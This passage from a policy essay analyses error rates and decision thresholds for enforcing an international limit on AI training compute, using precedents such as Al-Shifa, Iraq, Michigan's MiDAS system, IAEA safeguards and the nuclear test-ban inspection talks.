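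The strike killed a night watchman and destroyed a major source of Sudan's medicines. A chemist hired by the factory's owner tested the ruins and found no EMPTA. The United States froze the owner's bank accounts and released them the following year after he sued. It never compensated him for the factory, and in 2010 an American appeals court dismissed his last claim, ruling that the choice of a military target is a political question that judges should not review.

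The case remains disputed. Clinton administration officials continued to defend the decision, but the government never published all its evidence and no independent body investigated. It is also unknown how many people died indirectly from the loss of medicines. Some estimates run to tens of thousands, but these are guesses. The missiles made the dispute harder to resolve by wrecking the site investigators would have needed to examine. A strike on a data centre would likewise destroy the chips and records that could show whether the alarm was correct.

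The evidence against Iraq in 2003 was much more extensive, but most of it was wrong. American intelligence agencies had stated in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the biological case came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by March 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded. After the invasion, search teams concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991. A presidential commission later found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons. The war and the violence that followed killed nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

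An earlier miss contributed to this false alarm. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than Western agencies had believed. Analysts who remembered that failure were slow to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of innocence. Saddam Hussein also left some doubt about his weapons, partly to deter Iran. An AI company could similarly encourage exaggerated beliefs about its progress to impress investors.

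The false alarm over Iraq later made it harder to act on a true one. In August 2013 the British Parliament refused to support strikes on Syria over a chemical attack, and many speakers cited Iraq. Within weeks, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons.

People still argue over how much the analysts made honest mistakes and how much political leaders exaggerated the evidence for a war they wanted for other reasons. If exaggeration was mainly to blame, a more accurate detector would not have prevented the invasion of Iraq. Neither Iraq nor Al-Shifa gives an error rate that a designer could reuse, because both were individual judgements about secretive adversaries. An AI authority, by contrast, would have meters at declared sites and, in most cases, operators with good reason to cooperate.

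### Michigan's fraud system, 2013–2015

The closest precedent for automated enforcement is MiDAS, a program the state of Michigan used from October 2013 to August 2015 to search unemployment claimants' records for signs of fraud. In many cases MiDAS also issued the fraud finding, without any human decision. The state demanded repayment with penalties and seized money from people it had accused.

One cause of error was that the agency averaged each quarter's employer-reported wages across the whole quarter. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could appear to have earned wages while unemployed. According to the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency Making Progress in Reviewing Insurance Fraud Determinations* (2017), averaging played a part in 72% of the findings that the agency had by then reversed in cases with some staff involvement.

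The most quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the agency's later and fuller review, which covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed | Upheld |
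|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |

Overall, about 70% of the findings were wrong, and even with an investigator involved, more than two in five were. The last column is the system's precision as judged by the agency itself. The review did not measure how many frauds MiDAS missed, since it covered only people whom the agency had already penalised. The difference between the rows is not a precise measure of how much the investigators helped, because the cases sent to them may have been stronger to begin with.

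In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS was therefore better at detecting overpayments than fraud, much as the published AI detectors can detect training but not whether it is forbidden.

The draft treaty would avoid errors about intent by making intent irrelevant. That would improve the detector's measured precision without helping people who broke the rules by accident. A university laboratory that miscounted its operations would be a true positive and could face penalties designed for a secret weapons programme.

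The agency also had a financial interest in its findings. A state fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Some of the money came from real fraud, but an authority that keeps the fines it imposes has less reason to look for its own mistakes.

Michigan's claimants were people who had lost their jobs, and few could afford a lawyer. Most operators of large computing sites could contest a wrong finding immediately, so errors on this scale would probably be discovered much sooner.

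### What a miss costs

Estimates of the harm from one missed violation range from almost nothing to human extinction. In a post on countries outside the treaty, MIRI argues that the worst outcome is possible, and that a single reckless project that reached superintelligence would cancel out the restraint of every country that had complied. Nobody could reverse the result, so a penalty afterwards would be pointless. There might also be little time to intervene. Scher and colleagues think AI systems able to do AI research could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry works to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

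Some researchers reject the premise. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful AI will change the world over decades, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly. They think societies should prepare to withstand accidents and misuse, and that trying to restrict the technology to a few actors could make societies more fragile. If they are right, a missed training run would be an ordinary regulatory failure.

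Others accept the danger but doubt that one missed run would bring it about. There is good evidence for this for runs just above the limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, several times the proposed limit. Anyone can download either model, and neither has caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins, so the first violations would probably fall within their safety margin. A project aiming at superintelligence would need many runs over a long period, giving the authority more chances to detect it. With a 40% chance of detection each year, a three-year project would have a 78% chance of being caught. This assumes that the chances are independent, but a hiding place that worked in the first year would probably work in the second.

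MIRI's figures make it hard to be confident that later detection would come in time. In MIRI's post on covert projects, the author guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring and hopes that this would be too few for a serious effort. In a year, 10,000 H100s could perform about 300 times the computation of the largest permitted run, and 500,000 more than 15,000 times as much. The hidden chips would probably belong to many different owners, and some would wear out. But a government with even 10,000 of them in one place could do far more than break the limit once.

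The harm from missing a guilty project depends on the project's size and on how much an enforcer could still prevent after discovering it. Finding a laboratory halfway through a year of forbidden training would prevent most of the harm that a prompt alarm would have prevented, but finding it after its staff had copied the finished model to other countries might prevent very little.

The belief that a miss could end humanity would justify accepting almost any number of false alarms if the responses were always mild, but it does not justify this for military strikes, because a mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed state could also kill hundreds of millions of people. An enforcer considering bombing a data centre in such a state has to weigh two possible catastrophes, and the probability of each depends on how good the evidence is.

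### What the draft treaty does about wrongful action

Both versions of the draft treaty have a procedure for disputes. A government that suspects another of a violation notifies that government and the Executive Council. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the government that raised the suspicion may ask the council to help settle the matter or to order a challenge inspection. The council can call for further documents and hold closed technical sessions. If the council finds a violation, it may impose extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

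These actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks. A government may take them when it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and outside emergencies the government must first try milder measures such as sanctions. It must also publish a statement, as soon as security permits, that identifies the target and sets out the conditions for stopping. Other parties agree not to retaliate against actions that meet these requirements.

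The safeguards are weakest when a government acts quickly on a mistaken alarm. Neither draft specifies how probable a violation must be for the evidence to count as credible. Scher and colleagues hope the dispute process, which takes hours or days, will be fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling. They concede that no agreement can stop a government from acting on its own judgement of what its security requires. The council reviews each action only after it has begun.

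It also matters who reviews an attack. In Scher and colleagues' version, the council at first is just the United States and China, the two countries most able to carry out a strike, so each would be judging either itself or the partner the treaty depends on. The If Anyone Builds It draft has a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority vote, which gives an injured country a better chance. But its voting rules don't require a member to abstain when the council reviews that member's own attack.

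If the council decides that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the same measures it uses against AI violators, such as ordering more monitoring of the attacker's chips or calling for sanctions. None of the available measures provides for rebuilding the data centre, and neither draft contains a clause on compensation.

MIRI's post on covert projects describes the attitude its author expects from frightened leaders as "verification at gunpoint". A country that cannot prove its innocence to their satisfaction would face the destruction of its AI infrastructure. The accused therefore bears the burden of proof, and an innocent operator can meet it only if a test can distinguish its work from banned training. For some lawful workloads, no such test exists yet.

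### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments may act against a rival's AI project without waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states can already stop one another from gaining a monopoly on advanced AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's project would begin with espionage. It could then secretly tamper with the training so that the finished model performed badly, attack the site's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the building. If every government expects this, none should think it worthwhile to race for dominance.

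This kind of deterrence has no council or dispute process, so a mistaken government would act without hearing from the target. The target might never find out about the sabotage, because engineers whose model turned out worse than expected would probably blame their own methods. The saboteur would have no chance to learn that the project was harmless.

The central objection, which the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), is that deterrence requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got, but chips and buildings are poor indicators of a model's capability. An observer could miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needed no new data centre, or mistake an ordinary expansion for a bid for dominance. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, adds in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a nuclear attack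 is unmistakable, whereas there is no clear point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Two governments could sincerely disagree about whether one of them had gone too far.

The side that expects to be attacked can also misread events. Suppose large data centres suffer 50 serious failures a year from ordinary causes and one from sabotage. A government that blamed its rival for every failure would be wrong 98% of the time.

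Hendrycks and his co-authors offer the partial answer that spies and insiders can report on a project's actual progress, which satellites cannot see. They also suggest having AI systems inspect a site's code and report only whether it complied. Such inspections would help if both sides trusted the software, but governments that could agree on them would already be close to a treaty. Spies are less reassuring, since human sources supplied much of the mistaken intelligence about Iraq.

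### Appeal and compensation

A right of appeal does little good if people seldom use it. In Michigan, people appealed in only 4,955 of about 67,700 penalised cases, or 7%. The agency later found that 70% of the cases without an appeal were wrong. If it had relied on appeals to find its mistakes, it would have left more than 44,000 wrong findings in place. An authority that enforces an AI ban should therefore have an independent reviewer check every serious penalty, whether or not the operator objects.

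The timing of an appeal matters as much as access to one. A company left without computing power for two years may not survive long enough to win its appeal. The authority could make a halt expire after a few days unless a reviewer extends it. Any hearing about a strike has to come before it, because a strike can't be lifted afterward.

People wrongly accused in Michigan waited a long time for compensation. The agency's review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million. Claimants also sued over the seizure of their property without due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million a few months after its Supreme Court ruled that they could receive damages (State of Michigan, 2022). The settlement excluded some people whom the agency had wrongly accused (Michigan Public, 2022). About 3,000 claimants shared the money (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated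 System Finally Settled*, 2024), an average of less than $7,000 each. A court gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after MiDAS issued its last automatic finding (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

Governments sometimes pay each other much faster. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The United States called the bombing a targeting error. By December it had agreed to pay $28 million for the property damage, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reached Agreement on Compensation* (2000). It paid nothing for the Yinhe's lost weeks or for the Al-Shifa factory, cases in which it had acted against the target it intended and maintained that its evidence had justified doing so.

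Most false alarms from a detector would resemble the Yinhe case. The software would have worked as designed and the official would have followed the rules, so if compensation required proof of bad faith or carelessness, almost no operator would receive any. The alternative is to pay every innocent operator for its losses, regardless of fault. In the earlier example, a fund covering $24 million a year for five-day halts would cost each of the 10,000 sites $2,400 a year. About once every two years, the fund would pay a violator whom inspectors had wrongly cleared, which would add very little to the cost.

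An enforcer might object that having to pay would make it hesitate when speed matters, as Gates worried after the Yinhe. A shared fund reduces this risk because the official who orders a halt is not spending the inspectorate's budget. It also gives the official less reason to be careful, so the authority would need to publish how often the fund paid out and for which kinds of alarm. The losses from sabotage or a strike could exceed what such a fund could hold, and the government that acted would have to pay them itself.

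## Setting acceptable error rates

The size of these losses determines how sure an authority should be before it acts. The authority can choose the response with the lower expected loss. Alternatively, it can set a limit on how many innocent sites it is willing to flag and then catch as many violators as that limit allows.

### Minimising expected cost

Let *p* be the probability that a site is a violator, given all the evidence so far. Let *A* be the net cost of acting against an innocent site, compared with leaving it alone, and *B* the net loss from not acting against a violator, compared with acting. An authority that acts can expect to lose (1 − *p*) × *A*, and one that does nothing can expect to lose *p* × *B*. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *B* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *A*, which is the same as

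*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio of *A* to *B*, so the authority can set it by deciding how many wrongful inspections, for example, would be as bad as one missed violator, without putting a dollar value on either. The next table uses invented values, with *B* set to 100.

| Response | Cost if the site is innocent (*A*) | Action threshold | After a first alarm (4.5%) | After a confirmed alarm (68%) |
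|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 | 1% | Act | Already done |
| Halt | 50 | 33% | Wait | Act |
| Strike | 1,000 | 91% | Wait | Wait |

These answers are sensitive to the base rate and to inspectors' errors. If only 1 of the 10,000 sites were a violator, the probability that a flagged site was violating would be 0.9% after a first alarm, just too low for an inspection, and 30% after a confirmed alarm, just too low for a halt. With 50 violators, the probability after a confirmed alarm would be 96%, above even the threshold for a strike. If inspectors wrongly confirmed 30% of lookalikes in the original example, the probability after a confirmed alarm would be only 12%, and a halt would be a mistake.

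The formula compares one response with doing nothing, but an authority that is considering a strike could usually order a halt instead. Suppose a strike prevents all 100 units of harm and a halt prevents 80, because some violators would restart elsewhere. Compared with a halt, the strike then prevents 20 more units of harm if the site is guilty and causes 950 more if it is innocent, so the probability of guilt would have to exceed 950 ÷ 970, or about 98%, to justify it. If a halt also prevented all the harm, a strike would add no benefit, so no probability of guilt would justify it.

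Alarms also differ in strength, and 4.5% is an average across all of them. Suppose the detector gives each site one of four scores and raises an alarm for the top two.

| Score | Share of innocent sites | Share of violators | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.1% | 40% | 400 | 17% |
| High | 0.9% | 55% | 61 | 3% |
| Moderate | 9% | 4% | 0.4 | 0.02% |
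| Low | 90% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0006% |

The top two rows add up to the running example's false-positive rate of 1% and sensitivity of 95%. Both rows are above the 1% threshold for an inspection. But the draft treaty caps the number of inspections, so a wasted visit also uses up a chance to visit another site. If that raised *A* from 1 to 4, the threshold would be 3.8%. The average alarm would still be above it, but a site with a high score would not, and an authority that looked only at the average would waste most of its visits on such sites. The authority should instead check that the weakest alarm it intends to act on is above the threshold.

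### Fixing the false-positive rate first

Governments may never agree on *A* and *B*, and nobody knows the base rate well. A method that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 works without *A*, *B* or the base rate. The authority sets a limit on the false-positive rate and looks for the rule with the highest sensitivity within that limit. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule flags cases from the highest likelihood ratio down until the false-positive rate reaches the limit.

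The four scores show why. Flagging every site with a very high score catches 40% of violators and falsely flags 0.1% of innocent sites. Flagging enough sites with a high score to produce the same number of false alarms would catch only about 6% of violators. Any rule that passed over sites with very high scores to flag sites with high scores would therefore catch fewer violators for the same number of false alarms.

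With a limit of 0.1% on the false positive rate, the detector catches 40% of violators, and with a limit of 1% it catches 95%. The authority could also base the limit on how many sites its inspectors can visit. If they can make 40 visits a year, they should visit all of the roughly 12 sites with a very high score and a random 28 of the 93 with a high score. On average, they would reach about 2.8 of the 5 violators, or 57%.

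This method still weighs wasted inspections against missed violators, though it can hide the weights. An authority that sets the limit at 0.1% is refusing to inspect sites with a 3% chance of being violators. By the formula above, that makes sense only if a wasted inspection is at least a thirty-third as bad as a missed violator. The limit also doesn't change with the base rate, so a 1% limit allows about 100 false alarms a year even if there are no violators. An authority that uses a fixed limit should calculate the weights it implies and ask whether anyone would defend them openly.

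### Targets for nuclear inspectors

The IAEA uses nuclear safeguards to try to detect states that divert nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards agreements called for timely detection of "significant quantities" but did not specify the amount or the deadline. An advisory group of technical experts spent several years on the problem. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group identified four parameters that needed numerical values and submitted estimates in 1977. The table gives the IAEA's current figures for the first two and values that safeguards analysts have used for the others.

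| Goal | What it fixes | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | The smallest violation that inspectors must be able to detect | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium |
| Detection time | How soon they must detect it | Based on the time needed to make bomb components: 7–10 days from plutonium metal, 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Detection probability | Sensitivity to a violation of that size | 95% |
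| False-alarm probability | The false-positive rate | 5% |

The first two goals must be set before the other two mean anything. "95% sensitivity" is meaningless until someone specifies how large a violation inspectors would detect and how quickly.

To meet a detection probability, the IAEA calculates how many items its inspectors must measure:

*n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*d*))

Here *N* is the number of items in a store, *d* is the smallest number that someone would have to tamper with to remove a significant quantity, and β is the acceptable probability of missing the theft (β had a different meaning in the discussion of power meters). If inspectors pick *n* items at random, they miss each tampered item with a probability of about 1 − *n* ÷ *N*, and they miss all *d* with a probability of about (1 − *n* ÷ *N*)^*d*. Setting that equal to β and solving for *n* gives the formula.

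Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. A thief who wants 8 kg must empty at least 4 of them. To limit the chance of a miss to 5%, inspectors must measure *n* = 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4)) = 105.4 cans, rounded up to 106. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that the formula approximates an exact probability, which gives 105 here. Accepting a 50% chance of a miss would cut the number to 32. The agency accepts such odds for some checks. In its example of a routine inspection of fresh reactor fuel, the detection probability is 50% for items missing most of their material.

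The formula assumes that inspectors never misjudge a can they measure. A thief could exploit this by taking 40 grams from every can. All 200 would then be defective, but a coarse instrument would miss the shortages. The IAEA therefore splits its sample between quick methods that detect an empty can and precise methods that detect a small shortage.

Some plants handle so much material that no test can meet all four goals. Inspectors compare the amount that should be present according to the records with the amount they measure. At a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects this comparison to have a standard error of about 1%. If the plant handles 1,000 kg a year, the standard error is 10 kg, which is more than the significant quantity of 8 kg. With a 5% false-alarm limit, inspectors would raise an alarm only if more than about 16 kg seemed to be missing, and they would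 detect a loss of 8 kg about 20% of the time. They could raise that to 79% by treating any apparent shortage as an alarm, but an honest plant would then trigger one every other year on average. Under the 5% limit, a loss would have to be about 33 kg, or four significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it. This is one reason the agency also relies on cameras and seals.

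### A significant quantity of computation

The AI literature has no agreed equivalents of these four numbers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says that verification should ideally give "early" and "reliable" warning, meaning that others would be very likely to detect a violation and would do so before the violator gained a meaningful advantage. A designer would still have to turn "very likely" and "meaningful" into figures.

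The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. By analogy, a significant quantity of computation would be the amount for which the possibility of training a dangerous model cannot be ruled out. The limit of 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues is a candidate. The draft sets a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, for work that starts from an existing model, much as the IAEA sets a lower figure for plutonium than for uranium.

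The analogy has weaknesses, however. Physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody can calculate how much training makes a model dangerous. Eight kilograms of plutonium will also be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as today, whereas better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. An article on compute monitoring in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, makes the same point about agreements that limit training runs. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, an authority that began with a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to lower it to about 10^23 after two years to keep the same level of protection. Each reduction would bring more lawful work close to the limit and probably increase false alarms.

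The time available for detection would depend on the size of the site. A cluster of 100 H100s needs 117 days to reach the limit, so a monthly check would leave inspectors time to intervene. A cluster of 10,000 needs about 28 hours. Since the draft gives a host country 24 hours to admit inspectors, an alarm would have to come within about four hours of the start, even if the treaty's council approved the inspection immediately. A cluster of 100,000 needs less than three hours, so inspectors could not arrive in time.

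The sampling formula gives a more encouraging result. At a site with 1,000 H100s, an operator who records what each chip did each day would log 365,000 chip-days a year. A banned run would use at least 11,700 of them, or about 3%. To keep the chance of missing the run to 5%, inspectors would have to rerun and check only 94 chip-days chosen at random. This assumes that the records cover every chip and that a check always recognises a piece of a banned run.

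The formula has no term for false alarms, which accumulate over repeated checks. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of innocent chip-days, 94 checks would flag 61% of innocent sites. To keep the false-positive rate at 1% per site-year, each check could have a false-positive rate of only about 1 in 9,400.

### Whether a catastrophic miss justifies acting on almost any alarm

Someone who believes that one missed project could lead to human extinction will think a *B* of 100 is far too low. The next table shows how the action thresholds change with *B*. The first column might suit a reader who expects a miss to be an ordinary regulatory failure.

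| Response | *B* = 10 | *B* = 100 | *B* = 10,000 | *B* = 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection (*A* = 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Halt (*A* = 50) | 83% | 33% | 0.5% | 0.0005% |
| Strike (*A* = 1,000) | 99% | 91% | 9% | 0.01% |

As *B* grows, every threshold approaches zero. Once *B* exceeds about 21,000, an unconfirmed first alarm is enough for a strike. When *B* is 10 million, the threshold for a strike is 0.01%, which is below the base rate of 0.05%, so by the formula, all 10,000 sites should be bombed before the detector has scored any of them. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, so at least one step in the argument must be wrong.

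One mistake is to increase *B* without increasing *A*. A strike on a nuclear-armed state might start a war, whether or not the site was guilty. Let *r* be the probability that a strike leads to a catastrophe, and *q* the probability that an undisturbed violator causes one. If the two catastrophes are equally bad and outweigh everything else, their size cancels out, and a strike makes sense only when *p* × *q* is greater than *r*. If *q* is 1%, the risk of war would have to be below 0.7% for a confirmed alarm and below about 1 in 2,200 for an unconfirmed one. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that extinction is much worse than a nuclear war with survivors, especially if future generations count, and this raises the risk of war that one should accept. But the probability of guilt still matters, because it multiplies the benefit of the strike and has no effect on the risk of war.

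Another mistake is to overestimate what a strike achieves. Destroying an innocent site averts nothing, however terrible a miss would be. Even destroying a guilty one may avert less than *B* implies, because the formula counts each violator as a separate loss. If there are five forbidden projects and any one of them would certainly be fatal, stopping four saves nobody. An authority that attacked every flagged site would hit about 100 innocent ones, miss any violators at unlisted sites, and lose the cooperation it needs to find them.

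A third difficulty is that nobody can measure probabilities this small. If *B* is 10 million, the decision to strike depends on whether the probability is above or below 1 in 10,000. Defensible estimates of the base rate alone differ by up to a factor of fifty, and the detectors' error rates in the field are just as uncertain. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for your wallet and argues that even a minute chance of honesty makes it a good bet. They disagree about what is wrong with the argument, but a rule that depends most on the least reliable numbers is a poor basis for an attack.

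A more limited version of the argument still holds despite these replies. If a miss might be catastrophic, the authority should take cheap and reversible steps on weak evidence. At a *B* of 10,000, the threshold for a halt is 0.5%, so the authority should halt every site that raises a first alarm. This would include about 100 innocent sites a year, which it should compensate. It should also spend much more on second tests and on finding unlisted sites.

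The surviving argument doesn't rule out strikes. At a *B* of 10,000, a confirmed alarm has a probability of 68%, well above the 9% threshold. If halts prevent only 80% of the harm, a strike is better than a halt at any probability above 32%. If halts prevent 99% of the harm, a strike is better only above 90%. Reliable halts would therefore remove most of the case for strikes, which gives the people who most fear a miss the strongest reason to invest in them.

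### Three inspections or seven

Engineers can estimate error rates, but they have no special authority to say how many errors are acceptable. The negotiations over a comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty (CTBT) show how hard that question is to settle. Richards and Zavales (1996) recount the history of those negotiations in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. In 1958, American, British and Soviet experts agreed on a design for a network of monitoring stations that would identify 90% of events as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Some events would remain that only an on-site inspection could explain. The Soviet experts expected 20 such events a year and the Americans expected 100. The Western governments wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviet government wanted to set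 the number of inspections politically because it regarded inspectors as potential spies.

In 1960 the United States accepted a quota and proposed about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, then withdrew the offer in 1961. After the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev again accepted inspections, up to a maximum of two or three, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its proposal to seven. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

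American researchers estimated in 1962 that 10 to 15 sizeable events a year in the Soviet Union would remain unexplained. For a rough calculation, suppose there were 12, and that the Soviet Union also carried out three secret tests. If inspectors chose among the 15 events at random and always recognised a test, three inspections would have a 52% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have an 88% chance. Seismologists could help estimate these chances, but Kennedy had to decide whether 52% was enough, and Khrushchev had to decide whether four more visits by possible spies were too many. The War on the Rocks article argues that each proposed number of inspections was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept.

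Neither side compromised further, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal. Governments carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

The technical estimates were also wrong, which made agreement harder. In 1959 an American seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero, and say that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963. The experts had very little data, since only one contained underground test had taken place before the 1958 talks. Negotiators over AI would be in a similar position today, because nobody has measured how many lawful sites resemble forbidden training. A trial at a few hundred commercial data centres before the talks began could help them avoid arguing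 about resemblances that don't exist.

Even with perfect measurements, two governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm. After a confirmed alarm at 68%, a government with a *B* of 10 would not order a halt, while one with a *B* of 10,000 would consider a strike. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say that political actors will have to decide how much certainty they want, and note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They are fairly optimistic that governments could finely adjust the level of certainty, because there are many kinds of hardware checks and each can be more or less intensive.

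It would make sense for engineers to publish the sensitivity available at each false-positive rate, and for governments to choose a point on that curve and a threshold for each response. Governments should choose before the first alarm, when none of them knows whether the accused will be an ally, a rival or itself. The draft treaty's "credible evidence" standard for attacks does not set such a threshold. Governments would probably resist a number that limited their options in a crisis, but without one they would have to argue about the standard of proof and the evidence at the same time.

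### What could happen automatically

Proposals for AI have revived the old disagreement about automatic triggers. The draft treaty takes something like the Soviet position, with a fixed quota of challenge inspections and a political decision before each one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, prefer automatic triggers. They studied compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and observe that states tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful patron. If unusual computing activity triggered an inspection by itself, no government would have to make an accusation. They do not settle how to calibrate the triggers.

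An automatic inspection rule is hard to calibrate. To stay within a quota of 40 inspections a year, the authority would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.35%, which would also reduce sensitivity. It might be better to let alarms trigger inspections automatically, strongest first, until the quota runs out, with a few visits reserved for tips from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

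Milder steps are easier to automate. An alarm could make the software take more frequent readings, order the operator to preserve its logs, and request the record of approvals for the job. These steps burden an innocent operator very little, and promptly preserved logs may later help clear it.

A short pause in computing is a borderline case. It may be the only response fast enough for the largest clusters. If a five-day halt causes a loss of 50 units and the loss is proportional to the halt's length, a six-hour pause causes a loss of 2.5 units, which gives an action threshold of 2.4%. A first alarm, at 4.5%, is above that threshold. By the earlier figures for lost income, pausing 100 innocent sites a year for six hours each would cost about $1.2 million.

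But a pause prevents harm only if someone investigates the run before it resumes. If analysts could resolve only half the cases in six hours, and the unresolved runs then resumed, pausing would prevent half as much harm. The threshold for pausing would rise to 4.8%, and a first alarm would no longer justify a pause. An authority therefore shouldn't automate pauses until it has staff on duty to investigate the paused runs.

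Automatic pauses would need at least two other limits. Sites that serve hospitals, banks or power grids should be exempt unless a person approves the pause. And the software should stop ordering pauses when many sites raise alarms at once. The running example produces about two alarms a week, so twenty in one day would more likely come from a heat wave or a faulty update than from twenty violations. Analysts would then have to review those sites quickly, in case one was a violator.

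The same limits should apply to chips that need permission from a remote licensing system to work at full capacity. Harack and colleagues describe such licensing as one way to combine verification with enforcement. If the permission expired regularly and an alarm blocked its renewal, the site would halt without an order. The operator would lose as much as in an ordered halt, so the authority should apply the same threshold to blocking a renewal as to ordering a halt.

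Sanctions, sabotage and strikes should never follow automatically from an alarm, because they are hard or impossible to reverse. With the example's figures, even an alarm that inspectors have confirmed falls well short of the threshold for a strike.

Harack and colleagues suggest that people could take over when automated checks find something wrong. To limit what they could reveal, these people could work in a closely guarded data centre and send out a single bit for each case, meaning compliant or not. That would protect the operator well, but an official couldn't tell from a yes or no whether the assessors were 40% or 95% sure, and the choice between a halt and something harsher depends on the difference. Two bits would allow four levels of confidence and disclose very little more.

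## How error rates change the behaviour of those monitored

Operators can learn how an authority responds to alarms and change their plans, so the number of violators is not fixed, although the action thresholds were calculated as if it were. The running example's five violators a year are those who still choose to violate the rules after weighing the risk of punishment. A different detector or penalty would change that number.

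### When punishing the innocent weakens deterrence

Let *G* be what an operator gains by violating the ban, and *S* the penalty. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the authority punishes a violator and *q*₀ the probability that it punishes an innocent operator. A violator can expect *G* − *q*₁*S*. An innocent operator can expect −*q*₀*S*, because the authority sometimes makes mistakes. Complying is the better choice when

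*G* < (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *S*

Polinsky and Shavell's *Law, Public Enforcement of* (2008) credits Ivan Png with stressing in 1986 that missed violations and wrongful punishments both weaken deterrence, because the first make violating safer and the second make complying less rewarding. If the authority punishes 90% of violators and no innocent operators, a penalty of 100 deters anyone who would gain less than 90 from violating. If it also punishes 30% of innocent operators, the deterrent shrinks by a third, and the same penalty deters only those who would gain less than 60.

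The running example is far from that point. The table shows the largest gain that a penalty of 100 would outweigh under different policies.

| When the authority punishes | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Largest gain deterred | Innocent sites punished a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a first alarm | 95% | 1% | 94 | 100 |
| After an inspection confirms the alarm | 85.5% | 0.02% | 85.5 | 2 |
| The same, if inspectors confirm 30% of lookalikes | 85.5% | 0.3% | 85.2 | 30 |
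| The same, as one lookalike site experiences it | 90% | 30% | 60 | – |

With independent inspections, wrongful punishment barely weakens deterrence. Punishing after a first alarm deters slightly more, because fewer violators escape, but it punishes 98 more innocent sites a year. Raising the penalty by a tenth would deter just as much without punishing any more innocent sites. The base rate does not appear in the formula, so a policy can deter very well even if nearly everyone it punishes is innocent, and the objection to such a policy is the harm it does to those people.

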